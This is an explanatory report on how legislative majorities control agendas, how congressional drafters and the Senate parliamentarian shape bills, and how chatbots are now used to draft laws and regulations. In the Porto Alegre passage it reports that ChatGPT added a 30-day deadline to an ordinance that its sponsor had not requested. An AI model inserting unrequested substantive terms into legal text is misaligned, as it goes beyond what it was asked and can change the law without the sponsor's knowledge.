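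The US Senate went through a comparable change in 2001. On 24 May Senator James Jeffords of Vermont announced that he was leaving the Republicans and would vote with the Democrats on organising the chamber, which gave them the majority. The other 99 senators stayed the same. Votes on final passage before and after the switch indicate that majority status had a substantial effect on whether bills passed despite a senator's vote against them, even though Senate leaders have weaker control over the agenda than House leaders. But the September 11 attacks came less than four months later and changed much of what the Senate voted on.

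### Blocking rights across the states

The political scientists Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman compared legislatures in all 50 states, using votes from 1999 and 2000. According to Shor and Kistner's summary, majority parties had lower roll rates in chambers where the party controlled who sat on committees and where committees could refuse to send bills on. Roll rates were also lower where majority leaders set the floor calendar. GAVEL took much the same powers away from Colorado's leaders, so the comparison suggests that the pattern is not limited to Colorado.

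Jackman also found in later work that the majority party had weaker control in chambers where the full membership votes on committee appointments, or where the rules allow discharge petitions. This fits the idea that a committee's power depends on how hard it is to bypass.

Roll rates are weak evidence of whether laws end up different. *Stalemate in the States* measures how much policy changed in each state and finds less change where the majority party has gatekeeping rules. The result holds after accounting for the policy distance between the other actors who can block a bill. It matches the spending example, in which every programme between 50 and 80 stays at its current level once the majority party can keep bills from a vote.

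Legislatures write most of their own rules, which weakens comparisons between states. A united party may be more willing to give its leaders blocking rights, and it would also lose fewer votes even without them. Some of the difference that Anzia and Jackman found could therefore come from party unity rather than the rules. Colorado is better evidence on this point because voters imposed the change on leaders who opposed it.

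### The same rules under different parties

Shor and Kistner's study covers about 687,000 recorded floor votes in 99 state legislative chambers from 2011 to 2023. On average, 1.2 percent of votes rolled the majority party. This is higher than the figure for Congress, but the comparison is rough because the state figure includes votes on amendments and procedure.

Republican majorities had a roll rate of 1.6 percent, four times the 0.4 percent rate for Democratic majorities. In Texas, where Republicans have held both chambers for more than two decades, they were rolled on about one in twenty recorded floor votes.

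Different rules in Republican states cannot explain most of this gap, because it also appears within single chambers. In the New Hampshire House, the majority's roll rate was 4.5 percent under Republicans. It fell to 0.9 percent when Democrats took over for 2013 and 2014, then rose to 20 percent after Republicans won the chamber back. In Colorado, Republican majorities were rolled more than ten times as often as Democratic ones. GAVEL guaranteed bills a committee vote under both parties, so a majority that can no longer block bills without a vote can still avoid rolls if it has enough votes to defeat them.

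Republican majorities lost more often when they were more divided. They were especially likely to be rolled on bills that only Democrats had sponsored, with a roll rate of 5.8 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for Democratic majorities on bills that only Republicans had sponsored. Larger majorities of either party had fewer rolls, as Krehbiel's approach predicts even if nobody controls the agenda.

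A left-to-right line does not fully explain these votes. As one would expect, moderate Republicans voted with Democrats to roll their own party more often than other Republicans did. But some of the most conservative Republicans did so too, which Shor and Kistner treat as a puzzle. The bills passed, so these votes were not just gestures. Perhaps some of the bills set both ends of the spectrum against the middle, or involved issues that the line does not capture.

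Another theory of party power, conditional party government, holds that members give their leaders more power when the party is united and far from its opponents, so polarised chambers should have fewer majority rolls. Shor and Kistner found instead that when a state became more polarised, its majority party suffered more rolls, although it also passed more of the bills it supported. *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States*, which measures how far individual lawmakers' bills advance, finds more majority-party influence where the parties are polarised and the majority is cohesive. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a party can pass more of its own bills while also losing more of the votes that divide it.

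The majority party does not always control which bills reach a vote. In 2009 Joe Straus, a Republican, became Speaker of the Texas House with the support of a small group of Republicans and most of the Democrats. The Baker Institute's *The Democrats’ Stealth Influence in the Texas House* found that hardly anything passed that year over the objections of most Democrats, even though they were in the minority. Bills often passed despite opposition from most Republicans, and the most conservative Republicans were on the winning side least often. A Speaker elected by a coalition of both parties has good reason to protect that coalition, so it makes sense to ask who elected the Speaker before assuming that the majority party controls the agenda.

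Blocking rights seem to slightly reduce how often the majority party loses recorded votes. Majorities lose few votes even where their leaders cannot block bills, and in New Hampshire the roll rate varied enormously depending on which party was in charge. Most of the majority's success probably comes from having more members who largely agree. Blocking rights could still affect policy considerably, since leaders need to stop only the few bills that would split the party, and in California the bills they screened were the expensive ones. Kousser judges that the Suspense File tilts California's laws "a bit toward the left".

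### Bills the majority wanted and did not get

A majority party could have a roll rate of zero and still fail to achieve most of its goals. Rolls are bills that the party opposed but could not stop, so the roll rate measures negative agenda power, not positive agenda power.

The political scientists Jeffery Jenkins and Nathan Monroe proposed a fuller count of outcomes, which Shor and Kistner use. If most of the majority party opposes a measure, its passage counts as a roll and its defeat as a block. If most of the party supports it, its passage counts as a success and its defeat as a disappointment.

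A party can suffer a disappointment when some of its members join the minority to vote down a bill. It can also lose control of a bill through amendments. Opponents may add something that makes the bill impossible to pass, or replace it with a version that most of the chamber prefers but most of the majority party does not. Leaders who can bar amendments face less of this risk, so closed rules matter for positive as well as negative agenda power.

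On this fuller count, Democratic majorities in the states succeeded on about 95 percent of floor votes and Republican majorities on about 92 percent. Both figures overstate the leaders' success because they leave out bills that the leaders wanted but never brought up, knowing the bills would fail.

A high number of blocks on the floor may mean that a party's leaders have weak control in committee, because a bill that the party has to defeat on the floor has already got past its committee. Republican majorities defeated more bills on the floor than Democratic majorities did, but that doesn't necessarily mean they had stronger control. Shor and Kistner mention in a note that the median bill in the data dies without any recorded vote, so blocking in committee often goes uncounted.

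### Does agenda control win elections?

If cartel theory is right about why members hand over the agenda, a majority party that controls the agenda well should do better at the next election. Fortunato and Monroe tested this with 7,289 House contests in *Agenda Control and Electoral Success in the U.S. House*. They compared the majority party's record on final passage votes with its candidates' vote share, allowing for campaign spending, incumbency, candidate quality and the district's presidential vote.

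They found no direct effect. They then re-estimated their model in many forms to check whether the result depended on its setup. When they used roll rates, fewer than 1 in 1,000 versions linked more rolls to fewer votes with anything close to statistical significance. The fuller count of successes, blocks, disappointments and rolls gave no stronger evidence of an effect. Giving more weight to votes held shortly before an election did not change the result.

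This is strong evidence that a few more rolls in a session do not lose the majority party votes. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the party lost control of the agenda altogether, because that never happened in the data. Fortunato and Monroe acknowledge that successes dominate every session so heavily that a reasonable reader might regard the remaining differences as noise.

Feigenbaum, Fouirnaies and Hall, in *The Majority-Party Disadvantage*, avoided this problem by studying state legislatures where a few close races decided which party took control. Luck plays a large part in such races, so parties that narrowly won a majority should be similar to parties that narrowly missed one. Winning the majority brought little or no advantage at the next election and led to clear losses later. Unlike Fortunato and Monroe, they could compare having the majority's powers with not having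 them. But unhappy voters also blame the majority, which could cancel out a benefit from controlling the agenda.

The two studies cast doubt on the supposed reason members let leaders control the agenda, but neither shows that leaders fail to control it. Members may simply care about policy, and Cox and colleagues do conclude that majority parties use the agenda to protect their members' policy interests. That works well for the member who wants 65 on the spending line but badly for the member who wants 52, who gives up policy each time the leaders block a bill and was supposed to get help with re-election in return.

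Fear of losing a position may explain her cooperation better. Kousser reports that California's leaders could immediately remove members of the Appropriations Committee who defied their decisions on the Suspense File. Two senators lost their seats on the committee in 2005 and two more in 2007.

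## How much power do the people who write bills have?

The lawyers who write bills for the US Congress make many choices that affect how a law works, but there is little evidence that they use those choices to pursue policies of their own. They cannot stop a bill, schedule a vote or bar an amendment, and a member who dislikes a draft can throw it away. Their influence comes mostly from technical knowledge that members and their aides lack, and from having too little time to serve everyone who asks.

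Congress has long treated drafting as a power worth keeping for itself. *The Congressional Bureaucracy* (Cross and Gluck, 2020) describes how it acquired its own drafters. In 1916 a research fund at Columbia University sent a law professor, Middleton Beaman, to help Congress write bills. The House tax committee came to rely on him, and the Revenue Act of 1918 created a permanent drafting service. One member explained that Congress should not be "a mendicant on Columbia University". The service then grew too slowly to keep up with the government, and executive agencies took over much of the drafting. By one representative's estimate, the House had about 14 drafting lawyers in 1970, when Congress reorganised itself and began to expand the staff. In April 2025 the House Office of the Legislative Counsel had 73.

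### From a request to a bill

A request usually comes from an aide rather than the member. Cross and Gluck found that members seldom take part in drafting and that even senior policy aides do not usually write statutory text. Aides send the office a policy outline, often as bullet points, and a lawyer there turns it into a bill. Sometimes the lawyer and the aide then pass drafts back and forth, especially if the aide is also a lawyer.

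Suppose an aide writes that the member wants to give working parents $1,000 a year towards child care. The lawyer first needs to know whether to write this as a tax credit, a tax deduction, a tax exclusion or a grant. Wade Ballou, who led the House office from 2016 to 2024, listed these four options when he described distinctions that AI tools get wrong, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*.

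A $1,000 deduction lowers a parent's taxable income, so it saves $220 for someone taxed at 22 percent and $100 for someone taxed at 10 percent. A $1,000 credit reduces the tax itself, so it is worth the same to both, provided they owe that much. A parent who owes no income tax gets nothing from a deduction and benefits from a credit only if it is refundable, meaning that the government pays out whatever is left over. An exclusion would keep employer spending on child care out of the parent's taxable income, which helps only parents whose employers offer it. A grant could reach parents who owe no tax, but Congress would usually have to fund it in a separate spending bill.

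The choice also affects which committee gets the bill. A tax credit would go to the Ways and Means Committee, which handles taxes, while a child care grant would normally go to the committee that handles education and labour. If one chair supports the bill and the other opposes it, choosing a credit or a grant can decide whether the bill gets a hearing. A careful lawyer would ask the aide which to use, and experienced sponsors think about it in advance. But an aide who does not see why it matters may accept whatever the draft contains.

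The lawyer also has to define terms, such as "State" in a programme that gives money to each State. A definition that covers only the 50 states would shut out the District of Columbia and tribal nations, as Engadget notes. Suppose the bill divides $100 million equally. With 50 recipients, each state gets $2 million and the District gets nothing. If the definition adds the District, all 51 get about $1.96 million, a loss of about 2% that the states would hardly notice.

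Then the lawyer has to fit the text into existing law. The U.S. Code arranges federal laws by subject in more than fifty titles. Congress has enacted about half of these titles as law in their own right, and a bill that changes one of them must amend the Code itself. The other titles only arrange separate statutes, so a bill must amend the original statute, such as the Social Security Act. A drafter who amends the wrong one can create a provision that has no clear place in existing law. Cross and Gluck report that such mistakes are not rare.

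After Congress votes, a separate nonpartisan office, the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, decides where to put new provisions in the parts of the Code that Congress has not enacted. It can change cross-references, add headings and move whole provisions into the notes, where Cross and Gluck say more than half of the Code's enacted text now sits. These changes don't alter the law, because the original statute still governs. But judges sometimes look for clues to a provision's meaning in its position in the Code, even though no member of Congress voted on that position, and Cross and Gluck argue that courts read far too much into such clues.

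The wording of a law can have large effects that nobody wanted. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, offered tax credits to people who bought insurance through an exchange "established by the State". Many states left the federal government to set up their exchanges, and opponents of the law argued that people in those states did not qualify. The law's sponsors said they had never intended this restriction. In *King v. Burwell* (2015) the Supreme Court rejected the opponents' reading by six votes to three, but criticized the law's "inartful drafting". If two of the six justices had voted the other way, millions of people would have lost their credits because of those four words.

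The case shows why a drafter's effect on the law is a poor measure of the drafter's power, since someone who changes policy by accident has not got their way. But such accidents may become more serious. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. BPC Action's *BPCA FY27 Leg Branch House Appropriations Requests* (2026), an advocacy group's letter to the House members who set the office's budget, argues that Congress now needs to write more explicit text.

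### What a backlog does

The House office has far more work than it can do quickly. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke told a House subcommittee in 2025 that his office had prepared 30,494 bills during the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). Members introduced only 10,564. The office also prepared 21,484 amendments. It had 61 lawyers in 2023 and 68 in 2024, so each lawyer produced an average of about 400 bills and amendments a year.

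There are almost three drafts for every introduced bill, so many drafts go no further. Burke does not say why. Members may have dropped some ideas once they saw them on paper, and some drafts may have been alternatives to each other. Bills that die at this stage are even harder to study than bills that die in committee, because the office's work is confidential and most of the drafts never become public.

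In the first 60 days of the next Congress, the office received 5,623 requests, up 72 percent from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. The number of bills introduced rose by 39 percent. Amendments to large bills add to the load. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the annual defence bill for 2025, and the House agreed to 338 of them, which took the bill from 1,008 pages to 1,484. *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel* had warned in 2024 that the legislative process could not sustain this level of effort.

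The office has hired many lawyers, but its lawyers are now less experienced on average. In 2018 it had 47 lawyers with an average of 15.5 years' experience, and 40 percent of them had served less than ten years. By April 2025 it had 73 lawyers with an average of 12.1 years, and 56 percent had served less than ten. Burke testified in March 2026 that it had 78 lawyers, 58 percent of them with less than ten years, according to Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*.

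Hiring more lawyers does not help immediately, because training them takes senior lawyers away from drafting. Ballou explained that new lawyers serve a two-year apprenticeship, typically with two senior lawyers training each of them. In the 2025 budget year the office planned to hire eleven lawyers, four of whom had worked there before and needed no training. At two trainers each, the other seven would require fourteen training assignments, and only about 32 lawyers in the office had ten years' service.

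All this gives the office some unintended influence over timing. Cross and Gluck report that when Congress is busy, the drafting lawyers have to put committee chairs and party leaders first, treating the two parties equally. In Burke's example, a health finance team falls behind on new bills because a committee is about to hold a markup. A junior member who wants a health bill then has to wait because a chair has scheduled a markup on something else.

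A chair who controls a committee's timetable also has some control over the drafting queue, without having to ask for it. A delay in drafting can matter as much as Howard Smith's delay of the 1956 civil rights bill did. A bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress dies, so a member who receives a draft in the last autumn has very little time to advance it. The drafting office gains nothing from such delays, and it would need to know a lot about the politics of each bill to use them deliberately. There is no published measure of how long different members wait for drafts, so it is impossible to tell how often a late draft deprives a member of a real chance to pass a bill.

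Members can avoid the queue by getting their text elsewhere, which limits the office's influence much as discharge petitions limit a committee's. Writing a plausible bill without the office used to take a lot of work. Lobbyists have long been willing to do it, and aides can now ask a language model. If the member wants a legal review, the office then has to check the result. In March 2026 Burke warned that outside text, whether written by a person or a computer, takes considerably longer to check and correct, according to The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by Politico. The article adds that delays could lead members to introduce such bills without showing them to the lawyers.

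One way the office handles its backlog is a "formatting only" track. Clients who already have text can ask the office to put it into proper bill form without reviewing its legal content. Burke described this as part of a triage system. He said some clients do not want a full review, and the sooner the office finds this out, the sooner its lawyers can turn to clients who do.

That is a sensible way to ration lawyers' time, and some bills probably need no review because their sponsors introduce them mainly to make a point. But it also lets an aide in a hurry skip legal review. A bill with a faulty definition of "State" would come back correctly formatted but with the definition unchanged. Burke mentions no label telling other members which bills took this track, so a reader could easily assume from a bill's professional appearance that a House lawyer had checked it.

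The backlog also makes it harder for aides to supervise drafters. The office teaches aides how legislation works largely by drafting with them, and Burke said that excessive workload leaves too little time for this. An aide who gets a finished draft of the child care bill by email may not know that a credit and a deduction help different parents, which an aide who sat through a drafting session would know. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) argues that the present strain reflects a decades-long decline in Congress's ability to have experts work on policy before it becomes law, and that the harm is clearest in technical fields such as tax.

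### What studies of drafters have found

Most of what researchers know about drafters comes from asking them. In *The Politics of Legislative Drafting* (2002), the law professors Victoria Nourse and Jane Schacter interviewed staff who wrote bills for the Senate Judiciary Committee. They wanted to test the assumption in many court opinions that legislators know the existing law in detail and choose each word with the courts' rules of interpretation in mind. They found that aides, lobbyists and professional drafters wrote the text, and elected members generally did not. The drafters knew the courts' rules but did not apply them systematically, and they often cared more about reaching agreement and getting something done than about perfect clarity.

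Bills are sometimes vague on purpose. If two senators can agree on "reasonable" but not on a number, a lawyer who insisted on a number could stop the bill from passing. Some of what looks like careless drafting is therefore a choice by the politicians.

Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman ran a much larger survey, published as *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013). They questioned 137 congressional counsel, lawyers who work on legislation for committees and for the House and Senate drafting offices, including 28 from the drafting offices. One respondent said that these offices draft 99 percent of statutory text, and another said that "Legislative Counsel drafts everything."

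These answers seem to conflict with Nourse and Schacter, who found aides and lobbyists writing bills too. This may be partly because the Judiciary Committee employs many lawyers, who are more willing to write their own text. "Drafting" can also mean different things. A lobbyist may supply three pages that the office reworks into a bill, and both could truthfully claim to have drafted it. The 99 percent figure is one person's estimate, and it predates language models that could write bills.

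Cross and Gluck widened the subject to nine nonpartisan offices that serve Congress, including the drafters, the budget analysts and the parliamentarians. Between 2017 and 2019 they interviewed more than twenty people who worked in these offices, and they drew on more than thirty interviews from the earlier survey. To check these accounts, they also spoke to twenty aides who worked for members or committees, and the aides largely confirmed them. Several people said that without these offices, power would shift further towards party politics and interest groups.

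Interviews can show how a drafting office works, but they are weak evidence of whether it is biased. Drafters' jobs depend on a reputation for neutrality, so they have a strong reason to describe themselves as neutral. The aides have less reason to flatter them, but they cannot report drafting choices they did not notice. None of the three studies compared members' requests with the text they got back, which would be the most direct test. The House office is legally required to keep its dealings with members confidential, as a lawyer does with a client, so researchers cannot normally see the requests.

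### Why drafters mostly stay out of policy

Several restraints probably keep drafters from pushing their own policies very far. The Speaker must by law choose the head of the House office without regard to party, and the job customarily goes to one of the office's longest-serving lawyers. The office works for both parties, so a lawyer might write a motion for the minority to use against a bill that a colleague drafted for the majority. If either party suspected that its drafts were getting worse treatment, it would stop trusting the office with its plans.

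The office's survival has depended on that trust. When Republicans took over the House in 1995 after forty years in the minority, they cut staff across Congress and abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science. They kept the drafting office, partly because it had worked closely with Newt Gingrich and other Republicans when they were in the minority, a former official told Cross and Gluck. The new leaders also needed people who could write the bills they had promised. This is an interested party's recollection, but the episode gives drafters a practical reason to be scrupulous.

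Confidentiality stops a drafter from warning one party about another's plans or trading drafts for favours, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the drafter followed the client's instructions. The client is therefore the main check. A member can reject a draft, ask for changes or go elsewhere, and Ballou told Congress that any new drafting software must allow only changes that the member or committee has authorised. This check works well for matters the client understands. For example, a member who asked for a grant would object to a tax credit. It works less well for details the member never considered, such as whether the District of Columbia counts as a state, because the member gave no instruction to compare with the draft.

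In the earlier spending example, a drafter who wanted 70 million dollars when the member wanted 50 could not simply write 70, because anyone reading the bill would see the number. The drafter has more freedom over details such as who is eligible or when payments start, but only if the member, the aides and later the committee fail to notice. An opposing party's lawyers also read important bills closely, so drafters probably have the least freedom on major legislation and the most on minor provisions that few people read.

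Drafters could still influence policy without any partisan aim. A lawyer may prefer arrangements that have worked in earlier laws, or tell an aide that a new idea would be difficult to write. Some of this is probably good advice. Over thousands of requests, it could also tilt legislation towards familiar designs. That effect seems plausible, but nobody has measured it.

### The Senate parliamentarian and the Byrd rule

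The Senate parliamentarian, an unelected adviser who interprets the Senate's rules, has power much closer to a gatekeeper's. The parliamentarian's advice matters most on reconciliation bills, which are budget bills that opponents cannot filibuster. These bills can pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, so a majority party has reason to use them for anything it wants to pass.

The Byrd rule limits what can go into budget reconciliation bills. A provision breaks the rule if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. It also breaks the rule if it increases the deficit beyond the years the bill covers or changes Social Security. Any senator can object to such a provision. The presiding senator then rules on it, by custom following the parliamentarian's advice. A provision that breaks the rule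 is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. Aides from both parties argue their cases to the parliamentarian beforehand, and as a result many provisions are dropped or changed before the bill reaches the floor. According to Townhall's *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (2026), this frustrates House members, since provisions they have passed can disappear at the last minute.

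The 2025 tax and spending bill is an example. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to 12 percent of the Fed's operating expenses. Senate Republicans wanted to cut that limit to zero. In June the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that this broke the Byrd rule. Republicans did not have the 60 votes to waive the rule, so they proposed a limit of 6.5 percent instead, which became law on 4 July. MacDonough's advice ruled out the majority's first choice and left senators to pick the new figure, much as a committee with a veto at the end of the process can make the chamber settle for less than it wanted.

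Such advice can decide less than it seems to. In February 2021 MacDonough advised that a $15 minimum wage could not go into the Democrats' pandemic relief bill, and many supporters blamed her for its failure. But when Senator Bernie Sanders forced a vote on setting the rule aside, he lost 42 to 58. Eight members of the Democratic caucus voted no, so the increase fell short of a majority as well as the 60 votes it needed. Some of them might have voted differently if the advice had gone the other way, though no one can know how many. At the least, the advice allowed Democratic leaders to drop a proposal that divided their party without taking all the blame.

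The parliamentarian's advice is not binding. The presiding senator may ignore it, and a majority can reinterpret the Senate's rules, as majorities of both parties have done to end filibusters of nominees. The majority leader can also replace the parliamentarian. Trent Lott did so in 2001 after rulings that frustrated Republicans, and the post had changed hands with party control in 1981, 1987 and 1995. But Cross and Gluck note that replacements later frustrated the parties that had installed them. Senators seem to accept unwelcome advice most of the time because they expect to need the same rules when they are in the minority.

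The Senate parliamentarian has more power than the drafting lawyers, and senators can see her use it. When she advises against a provision, the senators who wrote it know at once and can rewrite it, look for 60 votes or confront her. A drafter's choice of definition, however, may go through the whole process without anyone realising there was a choice.

### Bills written by outside groups

Interest groups also write bills to get particular policies enacted. Many publish model bills, which a legislator can introduce with few changes. The best-known source is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together businesses and mostly conservative state legislators. Groups on the left and trade associations write model bills too.

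For a 2019 investigation, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare the text of nearly a million state and congressional bills with known model bills. They found that over eight years legislators had copied more than 10,000 bills, about one in a hundred, almost entirely from models. More than 2,100 of these became law. The true figure must be higher, because the software could match only models that the journalists had found and would miss bills that borrowed an idea in new words.

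About a fifth of the copied bills passed, but this does not show that copying helped them, since legislators may choose model bills on subjects where they already have the votes. Copied text also does not prove that the group that wrote it changed anyone's mind. A legislator who already wanted the policy might otherwise have asked staff to write something similar.

At the federal level, the office that drafts bills for members of Congress partly limits lobbyists' influence. Lobbyists often bring their own text as a starting point, and the office's lawyers rework it for the member. Cross and Gluck see this as one way the office protects Congress from interest groups. The protection is limited, because the lawyers will faithfully write the lobbyist's policy if the member wants it. In 2013 the New York Times reported that recommendations from the bank Citigroup appeared in more than 70 of the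 85 lines of a House bill to loosen limits on derivatives trading. A version of the bill became law the next year as part of a large spending bill, which members had to accept or reject as a whole.

A group that writes a model bill has no duty to the legislator who introduces it and no need to serve the other side. It can also write the bill years before anyone needs it and offer it free. Such bills are most useful to legislators with little help of their own. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that states relied more on ALEC's bills where legislators had fewer staff and spent less time making policy.

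## Where is AI already used to draft laws?

Lawmakers, their aides and government agencies already use AI to draft legal text, usually by asking a general-purpose chatbot for a first version and passing the result to human lawyers. At least two adopted laws contain text that their sponsors say ChatGPT wrote: a city ordinance in Brazil and part of an Arizona statute. Most of the other known cases are bills, pilot projects or plans.

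Some of these systems write the text of a bill or regulation, while others check a proposal against existing rules or help human drafters with tasks such as summarising amendments.

### The first AI-written measures

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Representative Ted Lieu of California used it to write a House resolution in support of Congress focusing on AI. According to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Lieu called it the first federal legislation written by AI. This kind of resolution only states the House's opinion, so it could not have become law. The House never voted on it. Lieu announced ChatGPT's role immediately because he had used it in order to publicize the fact.

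In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre in southern Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He submitted the result without telling the other 35 councillors where it came from, and the council passed it unanimously. He revealed ChatGPT's role to the public only after the ordinance took effect in November, and told the Associated Press that the proposal would not even have come to a vote if he had said so earlier.

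The main idea was Rosário's, and the council had the whole text in front of it. But ChatGPT reportedly added a deadline he had not asked for. The city would have 30 days to replace a stolen meter, after which the resident would owe nothing for water. A human drafter also has to fill in details like this when the sponsor's instructions don't cover them.

ChatGPT wrote only part of HB 2394, a 2024 Arizona law that lets people go to court over deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings of them. The bill's sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, was having trouble with the technical definition of a deepfake, so he asked ChatGPT for one. That definition helps decide which videos the law covers. Kolodin told reporters how he had used ChatGPT after the governor had signed the bill.

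### Chatbot drafts in the US House

House aides and outside groups now send chatbot-written bills to the House's drafting lawyers, Owen Dahlkamp reported for Politico in August 2026. He interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the drafting office, according to Stan. Four congressional aides told him that using AI for drafting was becoming routine. A person who had advised the office on AI said its lawyers spent longer fixing AI drafts than they would have spent writing the bills themselves.

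Nobody has published timings that would confirm this, and several of the people Dahlkamp spoke to were anonymous. The lawyers are also most likely to recognise an AI draft when it is bad. If an aide uses a chatbot carefully and corrects the result, the lawyers may take it for ordinary outside text. The AI drafts they recognise are therefore probably worse than average. Still, the complaint fits what Burke told Congress in March about text from outside his office.

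Some of the errors are the ones described earlier, such as confusing a tax credit with a grant or defining "State" too narrowly. According to Engadget, a lawyer who had worked with the office told Politico that AI drafts also cite existing statutes incorrectly. Incorrect citations matter because many bills work by changing a few words of an earlier law. Suppose a bill strikes "$500" from section 12(b) of an act and inserts "$1,000", but the figure is in section 12(c). If nobody catches the mistake, Congress could pass the bill and leave the payment at $500, unless a court reads the bill as Congress meant it.

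Human drafters make such mistakes too. A bigger difference may be that a chatbot can produce the text before anyone has thought through the policy. TaxProf Blog describes how Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period, worked. Members might first discuss a tax bill in outline. Hussey would then question their staff about its consequences and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the text. The House tax committee gave up this approach in the mid-1990s, when it began to require legislative language before a markup.

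An aide who asks a chatbot for a finished bill skips Hussey's questions. Engadget reports that aides who draft this way have less need to learn the issue in depth. TaxProf Blog suggests that the same tools could restore some of the old process if aides used them over several rounds to compare alternatives and work out what the policy should be.

Congress has approved this use of AI within loose limits. Both chambers allow their staff to use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. House guidance allows AI to help write a bill but not to finalise it. Each office largely decides for itself how to apply this guidance, and no one the Post asked knew of either chamber disciplining a staff member for breaking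 the rules.

The public usually can't tell when an office has used AI. In the summer of 2026, however, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", which an aide had accidentally copied from the chatbot. Luna said that most staff use such tools and pointed out that this was legal. The slip proves that Claude helped with the summary, but not that it helped draft the amendment.

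### State legislators with little staff

State legislators often have more reason than members of Congress to use a chatbot. South Dakota has about 60 legislative staff, the fewest of any state, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). Kent Roe, a member of its House who also works full time as a farmland appraiser, runs first drafts of bills through xAI's chatbot Grok to refine his ideas, look for similar laws in other states and check whether a bill might be unconstitutional. He says he sometimes repeats a prompt ten or even a hundred times to find the right answer. Repeating a prompt guards against random errors but not against a mistake the model makes every time.

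A chatbot can also influence which bill a legislator introduces. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, used one to compare how different states protect the data they hold about people, and it pointed her to a California law. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to ask about its work on the subject, and introduced a bill based on California's. McQue reports that Priestley has another person review what she develops with AI. The review is her own practice, and she told McQue she did not know how many colleagues simply ask ChatGPT and trust the answer.

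In South Dakota, the head of the legislature's research staff says lawyers, editors and researchers still go over bills drafted with AI. No rules govern Kansas legislators' use of chatbots, according to Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*. Several legislators told the news service they needed the help because the legislature was moving so fast. In February, the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days.

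The Kansas legislature's technology chief, Altaf Uddin, does not want AI to write bills or amendments for the foreseeable future. He points out that adding or dropping a single "not" can change what a bill means. His caution applies to the systems the legislature provides, but members can still ask ChatGPT for text on their own.

### Regulations written with AI

A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under powers a legislature has given it. Legislators do not normally vote on regulations, so one written by AI can take effect without the floor votes that a bill needs.

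In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should be able to produce a draft within 20 minutes. He wanted a rule to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department wanted rules that were "good enough", not perfect or even very good.

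A month earlier, more than 100 employees had watched a demonstration at which the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. He asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got a document that looked like a notice of a proposed regulation. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself, which would go into the federal code.

Under the department's plan, its staff do the checking, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. One employee briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Two technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing. The reporting shows that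 department leaders intended to draft rules with AI and had probably tried it once, but not that any AI-written transportation rule had taken effect.

Speed could also backfire. A court can strike down a federal regulation if the agency has not followed the required procedures or given adequate reasons. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that careless use of AI could expose regulations to such challenges, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*

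Virginia went further than the federal government by making AI compulsory for one task. State law already required agencies to review each regulation every four years. In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered agencies to use AI in those reviews and started a pilot programme to find rules they could cut. The state had by then hired Vulcan Technologies, a company only a few months old, on a three-month, $150,000 contract, according to VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm* (2025).

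McQue describes the order as requiring agencies to use Vulcan's technology. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) says only that agencies had to use "AI solutions". Vulcan supplied the pilot, but agencies may therefore have been free to use other products in their regular reviews.

Vulcan's system gathered the state's regulations, statutes and court decisions in one database. It then matched each regulation to the statute behind it and determined whether the statute required that rule or left the matter to the agency. In Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025), the company's co-founder gave the example of an agency that might be charging a $300 fine under a rule the state had since repealed, when the current statute set the fine at $200. The system could also draft a replacement, but the agency decided whether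 to pursue it.

The co-founder, Tanner Jones, told Reason that the tool was neutral. It may have been neutral in analysing any one regulation, but the state was using it to look for rules to cut or simplify. Even a perfectly accurate search for unnecessary rules will push policy towards fewer rules if nobody also searches for missing ones. Here, the push came from an elected governor who had announced it openly.

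It is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. When Youngkin issued the order, agencies had already cut or eased 26.8 percent of their regulatory requirements. By January 2026 they had cut or eased 35.7 percent, or about 30,000 more requirements. But agencies were also making cuts without AI, and a single change can greatly affect the total. An earlier revision of the rules on access to state highways accounted for 21,684 requirements.

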